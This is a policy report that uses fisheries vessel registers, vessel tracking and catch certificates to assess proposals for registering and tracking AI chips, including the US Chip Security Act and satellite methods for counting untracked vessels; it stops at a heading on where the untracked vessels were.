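# A global registry of AI compute: lessons from tracking fishing vessels and certifying catch

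## Fishing vessels, AI chips and what a register of each must record

A compute registry would record the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), or the data centres that house them. It would list who owns the chips and where they are, and some versions would also record what the chips compute. Fisheries authorities have kept comparable records of fishing vessels for decades. Vessels, like chips, are expensive and mobile, and they pass between owners in different countries, so no government can track them on its own. The successes and failures of fisheries control are therefore evidence of how a compute registry might work.

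### AI chips and data centres

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a common reference point. Large models need thousands of these chips working together, so owners install them in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. AI supercomputers in early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). This is consistent with the rule of thumb in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that one megawatt powers roughly 1,000 H100s.

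Regulators are interested in chips because they are physical objects that someone must possess, unlike datasets and algorithms, which are easily copied. A handful of companies also dominate the chip supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this concentration could let a registry give policymakers precise figures for the computing power each actor holds.

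AI chips are what export-control officials call dual-use, meaning that they have both civil and military applications. The same processor can run a model that reads hospital scans or one that selects military targets. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries. It wants to know where chips are mainly to find diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to an unapproved user or country. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes diversion to China as indisputable but its volume as unknown. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify chip locations (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

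Much of the difficulty comes from how chips are sold. A designer often sells to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, and the chips can be diverted at each sale. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, told her that the ten or more schemes exposed by prosecutors and journalists are only a minimum. The true total would be twice the detected one if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times as large if nine-tenths does.

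### The States that share control of a vessel

Fisheries law divides control of a vessel among several countries, each named for its role. The flag State is the country where the owner registers the vessel. Its law governs the vessel on the high seas, and it must authorise and monitor the vessel's fishing. Owners can exploit this by choosing a flag of convenience, a registration in a country with which they have little connection. The coastal State controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and decides which foreign vessels may fish there. The port State is the country whose harbour the vessel uses. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, which has 84 parties, the port State must deny the use of its ports to foreign vessels implicated in illegal fishing.

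The market State is the country that buys the fish. *Seafood traceability for fisheries compliance* (Hosch and Blaha, 2017), a technical paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, splits this role into a processing State, where factories turn raw fish into products, and an end-market State, where consumers buy them. One country can hold every role at once.

Tuna and many other fish cross these boundaries, so countries that share a stock set common rules through a regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO), a treaty body for a species group or a stretch of ocean. All these authorities try to prevent illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. Illegal fishing breaks the rules of a country or an RFMO. Unreported fishing is fishing whose catch is not reported, or is misreported, to the authorities. Unregulated fishing covers fishing by vessels without nationality, fishing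 in an RFMO's area by vessels from non-member countries, and fishing on unmanaged stocks in ways inconsistent with States' duty to conserve them.

### One tuna vessel, from register to supermarket

Majuro, the capital of the Marshall Islands, receives about 1,170 visits from foreign vessels in a normal year. The Marshall Islands Marine Resources Authority (MIMRA) sets out the procedures there in its working manual, the *Fishing Vessels Inspection Plan* (2026), in enough detail to follow a ship through them. The ship might be a purse seiner (a vessel that surrounds a school of tuna with a net) that flies the South Korean flag and holds a licence for Marshallese waters.

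South Korea, as flag State, keeps the ship on its national register. The ship also has a number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Tracking*, an owner can repaint the name and change the flag overnight, but the IMO number stays with the ship. The ship must also appear on the Record of Fishing Vessels of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the RFMO for tuna in that half of the ocean.

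The Marshall Islands, as coastal State, licenses the ship and counts its fishing days, because a group of Pacific island countries has capped the number of days of purse-seine fishing since 2007. The company declares which of the ship's days at sea were not fishing days, and MIMRA's staff check that claim against the ship's positions and electronic logbook. MIMRA also aims to have an observer on every purse seiner in its zone to keep an independent record of the catch. A satellite transmitter reports the ship's position, normally every four hours but every 30 minutes during seasonal bans on fishing around floating devices that attract tuna.

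A ship's agent must notify MIMRA at least 24 hours before the ship arrives in port. The minimum rises to 48 hours for a ship that is on the WCPFC's record but has no Marshallese licence, and to 72 hours for one that is not on the record. Officers then check the ship's identity, whether its track matches its reported activity, and whether it had permission to be where it was. They use regional databases for these checks instead of asking the flag State, because the databases often hold more detail than the flag State does. This is a problem for any registry that would depend on what the country of registration chooses to report.

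MIMRA normally lets listed vessels into port but withholds permission to unload until officers have been on board, because a suspect ship turned away would become a problem for a neighbour with fewer resources. Delay is also expensive for the operator, which gives it a strong incentive to answer questions. Officers board all foreign vessels, according to MIMRA's *Port State Measures*, and Majuro is the country's only designated port for fishing vessels, so a ship cannot lawfully go to a laxer harbour nearby. The checks do lead to cases. RNZ (2020), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that a South Korean vessel was charged with illegal fishing on the basis of work by officers in Majuro.

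Next the crew moves the catch to a refrigerated carrier (transshipment). A purse seiner holds 800 to 2,400 tonnes, and the work can take a week. The recorded weight was long an estimate, often a figure agreed between the two ships, even though wages, insurance and payment depended on it. Since a trial in November 2019, MIMRA's monitors have hung scales from the crane hooks and read the weight of each netload. They put the error at around 1 per cent. Before the carrier leaves, officers compare a sample of its cargo papers with the receipts from the fishing vessels, and they can hold the carrier in port until someone explains any discrepancy.

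In a catch documentation scheme, certificates accompany fish from capture to market so that buyers can refuse uncertified fish. The European Union's form records the vessel's name, flag, IMO number and licence, along with the species, catch area, dates, and estimated and verified weights. For this catch, the Marshall Islands signs for the transshipment as port State, and South Korea validates the catch as flag State. Hosch and Blaha found that coastal States had no formal role in any of the schemes then operating, even when the fish came from their waters.

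Suppose the carrier takes the tuna to a cannery in Thailand. The cannery's processing statement lists the catch certificates for the fish it used, the weight of that fish and the weight of the product it made. An official can then run a mass balance, a check that the quantity leaving a step does not exceed the quantity that entered it. Under an agreement with the Thai authorities, MIMRA supplies its port records and gets accurate catch figures in return, which give it a second weight taken by people who were not involved in the first.

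At the EU border, the importer submits the certificate through a database called CATCH, which EU importers and authorities have had to use since 10 January 2026. It is optional for exporters and authorities outside the EU (European Commission, 2024). The EU scheme covers all imported tuna products, but *Unpacking the tuna traceability mosaic* finds flaws in it, and forged or reused certificates are a known problem. The European Commission can also punish a whole country, first with a warning called a "yellow card" and then with a "red card" that bans the country's fish from the EU market.

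### VMS and AIS

The transmitter on the purse seiner is part of a vessel monitoring system (VMS), which a fisheries authority requires so that it can track the vessel. Most ships in international trade carry the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed by radio to prevent collisions. Both systems can be used to plot ships on a map, but they differ in who receives the data and who can falsify it.

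VMS reports go to governments. Koehler (2022), in *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems*, compared ten RFMO programmes and found that only two, the WCPFC's and the South Pacific's, provided for simultaneous reports to the flag State and the organisation's secretariat. Elsewhere the flag State usually receives the data first and passes on what is required. In the eastern Pacific, members agreed in 2021 to send VMS data to the secretariat every two months from 2023, with a delay of up to 90 days. Officials can use data that old for audits but not to direct patrol boats. Governments treat the reports as commercially sensitive, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tracking Fishing Vessels Around the Globe* (2016) describes further confidentiality rules that typically apply when one government shares reports with another.

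AIS signals are public. Nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites pick them up, and companies sell the collected data to anyone. A researcher or journalist can therefore check a flag State's account of its own fleet, which VMS does not normally allow. But AIS is not tamper-proof, because the vessel's operator programs details such as the name and flag into the unit. Manufacturers design VMS units to resist tampering, and Koehler recommends official seals that show whether anyone has opened a unit.

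Only some fishing vessels must carry AIS or VMS. International safety rules require AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, but national requirements for fishing vessels vary widely, and Global Fishing Watch notes that no universal rule requires fishing vessels to carry a tracker. The length at which a vessel must carry VMS differs by ocean. Koehler's survey gives 24 metres in the eastern Pacific and 15 metres for vessels that fish beyond national waters in the Atlantic, while the WCPFC requires VMS on authorised vessels of any size on the high seas.

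### How much fish escapes control

*Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, a review in PNAS (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026), puts the illicit trade in wild-caught marine fish at 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year between 2015 and 2019. That was 8 to 15 per cent of the world's marine catch, and it was worth US$6.2 to 12.2 billion a year.

The estimate is indirect. It starts from catch reconstruction, a method for working out how much fish fleets took without reporting it, and then assumes that a certain share of that catch entered illicit trade. The top of the range is almost twice the bottom. Comparisons over time are even less reliable. For 2005 to 2014 the same approach gave 7.7 to 14 million tonnes, worth $8.9 to 17.2 billion. Between the two periods the tonnage rose and the total value fell, which implies that the value per tonne fell by more than a third,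 although according to the review the price of wild fish rose by about 50 per cent between 2001 and 2023. A change in data or method probably explains part of that discrepancy. An older and often-quoted range, 11 to 26 million tonnes a year for 2000 to 2003, measures illegal and unreported catch rather than trade, so the lower recent figures do not prove an improvement. Le Billon and colleagues point out that a fall in unreported catch could mean less illegal fishing or more illegal fish passing as legal.

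It is clearer who takes the illicit catch than how large it is. Industrial fishing accounts for 82 to 93 per cent of it by weight. Of the world's roughly 3.5 million marine fishing vessels, about half a million are 12 to 24 metres long and only 64,000 are longer. A register that excluded vessels under 12 metres, the usual limit of small-scale fishing, would omit about five-sixths of the fleet but still cover the vessels behind most of the illicit trade. Proposals to register only large data centres follow the same reasoning; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives one megawatt as a possible threshold.

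### Which fisheries control matches which compute control

Researchers have proposed a compute equivalent for most links in the fisheries chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a chip registry, location tracking and on-chip metering of computation as separate controls. It rates a registry feasible in the near term and calls metering the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. In the table, ping-based location verification means timing signals between a chip and trusted servers to establish the maximum distance between them. Workload verification means checking what computation a chip or data centre has performed.

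| Fisheries control | Proposed compute control | What must hold for the match to work |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel register and IMO number | Chip registry with a unique identifier for each chip | The identifier stays with the chip through resale, and few chips escape the record |
| VMS or AIS position report | Location verification, for example ping-based | The signal comes from the right chip, and someone knows where that chip should be |
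| Flag State jurisdiction | Jurisdiction of the exporting country, the host country or the owner's country | At least one of them has both the power and the will to act |
| Port inspection | Inspection of a data centre | Inspectors can get in before anyone moves the chips |
| Catch certificate: chain of custody | Transfer declaration at each sale | Quantities reconcile from one holder to the next |
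| Catch certificate: lawful origin | Workload declaration | Someone other than the operator can verify the computation |

Each row is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt several. The flag row looks weakest at first glance. A ship on the high seas is under the law of one country by default. A chip is always on some country's territory, but its owner may live in a second country, its exporter may be subject to the laws of a third, and its user may rent it over a network from a fourth. Port inspection depends on ships eventually having to bring their fish ashore, whereas a chip doesn't have to move once it is installed.

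The certificate rows omit a larger difference, which is when the goods become illegal. Fish are legal or illegal from the moment of capture. As Hosch and Blaha put it, 'Fish do not become "IUU" in the can or the shop.' A catch certificate is meant to keep illegal fish out of the legal supply chain, and sellers need one because the best-paying buyers demand it. Smuggled chips usually leave the factory legally and are diverted from the legal supply chain at a later sale, and their final buyer has no use for a certificate. A transfer declaration would therefore have to reveal chips that are missing from records where they should appear.

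Chips are easier to identify than fish because advanced chips come from a few factories, whereas fish enter trade from millions of boats. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says it would be difficult to build a plant for unrecorded "ghost chips" that came close to the state of the art. A chip registry could therefore start out nearly complete, which no vessel register has managed, but keeping it accurate after the first sale would be harder. CSET recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location even when the chip changes hands, since a position report reveals diversion only if it can be compared with the location on record.

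The evidence for testing these hypotheses varies in strength. Legal texts establish what owners must report and who may see it, but not whether anyone complies. Satellite images are more useful for checking compliance, because researchers can use them to count ships and buildings without the operator's cooperation. Tracking signals show behaviour in detail until somebody switches off the device or falsifies its output. Ownership records and audits of certificates reveal errors in paperwork, and court cases prove particular diversions but do not show how many go undetected. For chips, much of the evidence comes from engineering tests and cost models, which depend on assumptions about how smugglers would respond. Field experiments, in which researchers vary the monitoring and measure how people respond, come closest to showing whether monitoring changes behaviour.

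## Proposals and bills for registering AI chips

Port officers apply fisheries law every day, but the legal texts on registering AI chips are mostly proposals and bills. These texts show what designers think a registry needs, and the successive drafts of one American bill show how much tracking is acceptable to companies and legislators, but they cannot show whether owners would comply.

### From a research paper to draft treaties

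Yonadav Shavit set out an early and unusually complete design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. It would let governments confirm that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to explain the snapshots to an inspector. Authorities would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could escape inspection by amassing untracked chips. The scheme needs a register because inspectors cannot choose which chips to examine without a list of them.

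*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry and colleagues published in 2024, proposed a chip register as a standalone measure. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip could carry a unique identifier to make smuggling harder. This is much less intrusive than Shavit's scheme because nobody inspects the computation, but officials would learn only how much computing power a company holds, not how the company uses it.

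The United States government came close to running a simpler register. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

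Draft treaties set the threshold far lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have members monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The executive order's threshold is more than 6,000 times the 16-H100 threshold because the order was meant to identify the few companies able to train the largest models, while the treaty is meant to stop anyone from assembling a large cluster out of small unrecorded ones.

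### The record of one chip

Together, the proposals imply a record of each chip from manufacture to disposal. The fullest legal wording for such a record is in the version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end-user of each exported AI chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export.

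Nvidia, as the designer, would open the record for an H100 going to a data centre in Malaysia by entering an identifier, the model and the date of manufacture. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern AI chips hold a cryptographic key that can prove their identity. This would be a better identifier than a serial number on a label, since smugglers relabel chips before shipping them on.

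At the first sale, Nvidia adds the name of the buyer, a server manufacturer. The manufacturer mounts the chip and several others in a machine and adds the machine's serial number, because from then on people will buy, ship and count whole machines.

The manufacturer sells the machine to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller in Malaysia. The buyer and seller should both report each sale so that the registry can compare their reports, as officers in Majuro compare the papers of carriers and fishing vessels. The buyer's report matters most, because if only sellers reported, the record would end with a lawful sale to Malaysia. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally, re-exports them to China and then disappears.

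When the data centre installs the machine, its operator reports the address, and an inspector or a signal from the chip confirms it. The end-user is harder to record. Engineers in Shanghai can rent a chip over the internet while it stays at its registered address in Malaysia, and a register that listed only the building's owner would not show this. The amendment has a field for the end-user but does not make clear whether a cloud customer counts as one.

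When a chip fails, the operator returns it for repair or receives a replacement, and the registry must link the two records. An operator could remove a working chip from the register by falsely reporting that it had failed. If 3 per cent of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 failed each year, the operator would report 3,000 failures, and a few hundred false reports might go unnoticed. An inspector could ask to see the broken chips, or the manufacturer could require their return before sending replacements.

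Finally, a witness trusted by the registry observes the chip's destruction, and the registry retires the identifier without deleting it. If a chip with that identifier later responds to a signal, officials will know the report of its destruction was false.

### First registration and the chips already sold

Creating these records is easier for chips than for boats, whose owners usually have to register them themselves. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A registry could therefore get most of its first entries from a few designers. It could then run a mass balance to check that the number of chips leaving the factory equals the number the designer has sold, kept in stock or scrapped.

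A register built on Nvidia's sales would have two gaps. Google and Amazon design AI chips partly for their own data centres, and because they don't sell the chips they install there, they would have to report installations instead. The larger gap is China, where companies such as Huawei and Cambricon make AI chips and have no reason to report to an American register. Transformer mentions reported efforts to triple Chinese output within a year. The register will become less complete as that output grows.

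Chips sold before a registry opens are a problem for every registry design. The June amendment would require security measures on chips when someone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, so it might never cover a chip already installed abroad if nobody resold it. The Commerce Department's separate power to verify ownership and location does cover chips that have already left the country. To register older chips, officials could start from chip designers' past sales records, ask current owners to declare what they hold, and offer an amnesty to those who bought in good faith. They could register chips with built-in keys through a firmware update. Inspectors would have to find any chips these methods missed.

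Growth in sales would shrink this problem quickly. If sales doubled every year, the register would contain half of all the chips ever sold after one year of full registration, and seven-eighths after three. But people who had smuggled chips would be the least likely to declare them, so the missing chips would not be a random sample, and officials should not assume that the old stock is harmless.

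### Which chips count, who reports and who may read the record

A register can list every chip or only clusters above a certain size. A cluster threshold keeps the number of entries down and spares universities and small companies, but an owner can stay under it by dividing chips among several buildings or subsidiaries. Registering every chip prevents this but creates far more paperwork. The June amendment takes the second approach but defines a chip narrowly, covering processors designed or marketed for data centres and leaving out ordinary central processors, network switches and consumer products. Shavit also exempted consumer devices. The exemption is sensible for privacy, though the words "marketed for" give a manufacturer some control over whether its product counts.

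Sastry and colleagues would require reports from everyone who sells a chip, whereas the executive order required them from the company that held the cluster. Sellers know when a chip changes hands but lose track of it afterwards. Operators know where the chip is now, but they also have the most reason to hide its location if it isn't where it should be. A register that collected reports from both could reveal contradictions between them, which is presumably why the amendment lets officials question anyone from the chip's designer to the security guard's employer.

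Who can read the register depends largely on who runs it. Researchers have proposed that international bodies run it, the Chip Security Act would give the job to the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia has started to do part of it privately. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, uses the records in its audits.

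Few designers want the entries to be public. The size and location of a cluster are commercial secrets, and a list of addresses would help thieves and, in wartime, an enemy's air force. A confidential chip register would resemble VMS more than AIS. As with VMS, researchers and journalists could not check a government's account of its own companies. Each government would also have to rely on the registry's staff for information about the others.

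### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May, according to the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill aims to detect diversion, so it requires less than a full registry would. Exporters would have to fit or apply a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any other country the Secretary of Commerce names.

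In the original bill, a chip security mechanism was any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. A substitute text that circulated in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025 added examples, and the June 2026 amendment lists these methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable
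- ping-based location verification, with signals from a trusted server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

An American company that chose attestation would have to show that it kept secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. The Secretary could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. For example, a cloud company with a good record might only have to sign a statement, while a customer of an unknown reseller might have to answer signals.

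The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared it with the original and found that most of the deadlines were longer, which she attributes to pressure from industry. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal experience, but comparing the passages she quotes with the June amendment shows that some duties weakened again between March and June.

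| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year; must require reports | Within one year; may require reports |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
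| Requirement to adopt the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

The change to the reporting rule matters for a register because a tracking system has to alert someone when a chip stops responding, and under the June wording the Commerce Department could decide that no one needs to be told. The March text also required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only as far as is consistent with the recommendations of a report that the department itself would write within 210 days.

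The record of locations and end-users was optional in both versions. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, because it would help enforcement now and treaty verification later. She also wants random inspections alongside the scheduled ones, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Her argument for a compulsory record has merit, because audits and attestations could satisfy the law without any central list of chips, and the United States would then have a tracking requirement but no registry.

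Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance if they are attached to it. By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Politico considered his endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so its wording may differ from the June amendment.

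The chip measures looked likely to pass, but not certain to. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65 per cent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill. If Congress enacted the June wording in December 2026, the Commerce Department's first report would be due in July 2027, its proposed rules in September and the first compulsory mechanisms in December 2027. If the Secretary wanted stronger mechanisms, they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

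### Arguments over feasibility and security

Supporters of the bill point to the weakness of ordinary enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff to follow chips through several resellers in several countries, and they could use a missing signal or a failed audit to decide where to look. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants officials to be able to tell which country any exported chip goes to. In July 2025 the White House also called on the government, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location verification, so the idea has had support from both parties.

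According to the bill's findings, the United States could also relax some export controls and let more countries buy chips in larger quantities if tracking made diversion easier to detect. The June amendment requires the Commerce Department to report on which controls it could loosen for chips with security mechanisms. Fisheries regulators use a similar incentive when they give certified fish access to the best-paying markets. For chips, however, looser controls would only be a recommendation to Congress, and a buyer who accepted tracking would have no guarantee of easier access.

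The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the bill throughout. In a July 2025 letter, it and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gives a different account of the views of Nvidia, the association's most important member. He said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom America. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster wants the bill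 to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Congress, the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free, and Nvidia said it was meant "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

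Cloud providers' adoption of the tool does not show that tracking works against customers who resist. Unlike a shell company that plans to vanish after one purchase, these providers have a continuing relationship with Nvidia and want to buy more chips. The 100,000 chips are also fewer than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers took to China in two years, according to the estimate Tavenner cites. The industry's objection is therefore strongest against a rule that relied on signals alone, which the bill does not impose. Audits and inventories are old methods that nobody calls infeasible, although they are slower and need inspectors.

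Other critics fear that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that manufacturers sell the same chips to American and allied customers. A hacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could learn the location of chips in military or government systems, or perhaps disable them. The original Senate bill gave this fear some basis, because it directed officials to study ways to modify how diverted chips function.

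The sponsors have since narrowed the text. As amended in June, it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), a geofence that stops a chip from working in certain places, or a physical change to the hardware. The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, and a timing signal need not reveal a chip's exact position or the data it processes. These changes address most of the objection about remote disabling but do less to address the risk of shared flaws. If Nvidia ships the same firmware everywhere, a flaw in it reaches American data centres even though the requirements do not apply there. A customer with unusually sensitive systems has a reason to prefer an audit, because it adds no code to the chip.

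The commercial objection is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to Washington and turn to other suppliers, above all Huawei. Transformer found Huawei far behind its American competitors in quality and quantity in 2025, which limits the danger for now. In case that changes, the amendment requires the Secretary to assess foreign competition every year. The Secretary may waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and several other conditions hold. The waiver also makes the tracking system fragile, since it could end tracking around the time buyers have real alternatives to American chips.

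### China's response

Chinese officials have treated chip tracking as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. It cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued against adding either.

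When Congress moved to add the three export-control measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing objected again, denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint covers the whole package, which would also bar sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to tracking alone.

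The 2025 summons is more informative because Chinese regulators were worried about chips that their companies had bought legally, and an assurance from the manufacturer did not settle the matter. Any future register that includes China would probably need a tracking mechanism that Chinese engineers could examine for themselves. Neither objection rules out a register that China partly controlled.

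### A national tool and a register that many countries would trust

The Chip Security Act is more like the European Union's catch certificates than the tuna commission's vessel record. The EU makes the rules for its own market, and exporters comply because they want to sell there. The United States could make rules for chips because other countries want to buy them. This kind of control doesn't need a treaty and can start as soon as one legislature agrees, but it lasts only as long as other countries need the market or the goods.

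The bill would need changes before it could serve as a shared register. It exempts every chip in the United States, so China could not use it to check American companies, although a treaty limiting AI development would have to bind both countries. Its location checks would also provide too little information. A signal proving that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of Singapore shows that it is not in Shanghai, which is enough for an export-control officer. Officials adding up a country's computing power would need to know which data centre held the chip and who was using it.

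What counts as a diverted chip also depends on American policy. In 2026 the US government allowed Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, while Congress was preparing to bar its more powerful successors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. A register of holdings would still be useful if that changed, because it would record who has the chips, regardless of who is allowed to have them.

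Host countries would want rights of their own. The June amendment requires the Commerce Department to work out how its rules apply where local law keeps data inside the country, but gives foreign governments no right to read the record. Malaysia, for example, could not use it to find out how many AI chips are in Malaysia. Coastal States are in a similar position under catch certificate schemes. A chip register could avoid part of this problem by sending each report to the host government and an international secretariat at the same time, in line with the WCPFC's practice for vessel positions. Neither would then have to rely on the United States to pass it on.

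## Satellite counts of fishing vessels and data centres

Researchers have used satellite radar to count fishing vessels missing from public tracking data, and have begun to locate data centres with satellite photographs and building permits.

Suppose radar shows 100 fishing vessels in a stretch of sea and 25 of them match an AIS signal. The other 75 are untracked vessels, which appear in satellite images but match no public tracking signal. The 75 per cent figure is reliable if the radar detects tracked and untracked ships equally well and the researchers match signals to ships correctly, neither of which is easy.

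### Finding ships by radar

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) maps large vessels in the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Several of the researchers work at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes ship-tracking data. They used about 750,000 images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites, which send out radar pulses and record the echoes. Radar works at night and through cloud, and ships reflect it more strongly than open water does. The images covered just over 15 per cent of the ocean, but more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place there.

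The team's software looked for bright spots. It compared each pixel with the water around it and flagged the pixel if

brightness > μ + nσ,

where μ is the average brightness of the surrounding water, σ is its standard deviation and n is a threshold that the team set between 14 and 24 for different satellites and years. Rough water reflects more radar, so a small boat is harder to pick out in bad weather.

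A neural network then examined a small image around each bright spot, rejected false detections and estimated the object's length. It distinguished real objects from false ones correctly in 97.5 per cent of tests, but its length estimates were typically off by about 22 metres, almost the full length of many fishing boats. The team also removed oil platforms, wind turbines, icy areas and cars. A car moving fast along a coastal road can appear in a radar image more than a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the sea.

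A second network classified the ships as fishing or non-fishing. Each pixel is about 20 metres across, too coarse to show nets or lines, so the network used the ship's estimated length and surroundings, such as water depth, distance from port and the usual traffic nearby. It was right about 90 per cent of the time. The team took the correct answers from AIS records, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy for ships without AIS. They warn that the network probably misclassified some fishing vessels as non-fishing in regions such as Southeast Asia, where few vessels broadcast.

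The team then matched the ships in the images to AIS signals. A vessel's nearest AIS message may have been sent well before or after the satellite passed, and several ships may be close to the expected position. The team used a year of AIS data to work out where a vessel of a given type and speed was likely to be after a given interval. They scored each possible pairing on that probability, on the radar's chance of detecting a ship of that size, and on whether the detected ship and the AIS vessel agreed in length. They calculated that vessels with AIS should have been detectable 17 million times in the images, and set the minimum score to produce that many matches. A lower minimum would have made more ships look tracked.

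The researchers measured how many ships the radar missed by checking its detections against vessels whose AIS signals placed them inside an image within two minutes of its capture. The radar detected more than 95 per cent of those over 50 metres long and around 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres. Detection fell steeply below 25 metres, and the radar missed most boats under 15 metres. The researchers used these rates in the matching but did not raise their totals to include the missed boats. Small boats are the least likely to carry AIS, so the true untracked share is probably higher than the published one.

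### Where the untracked vessels were

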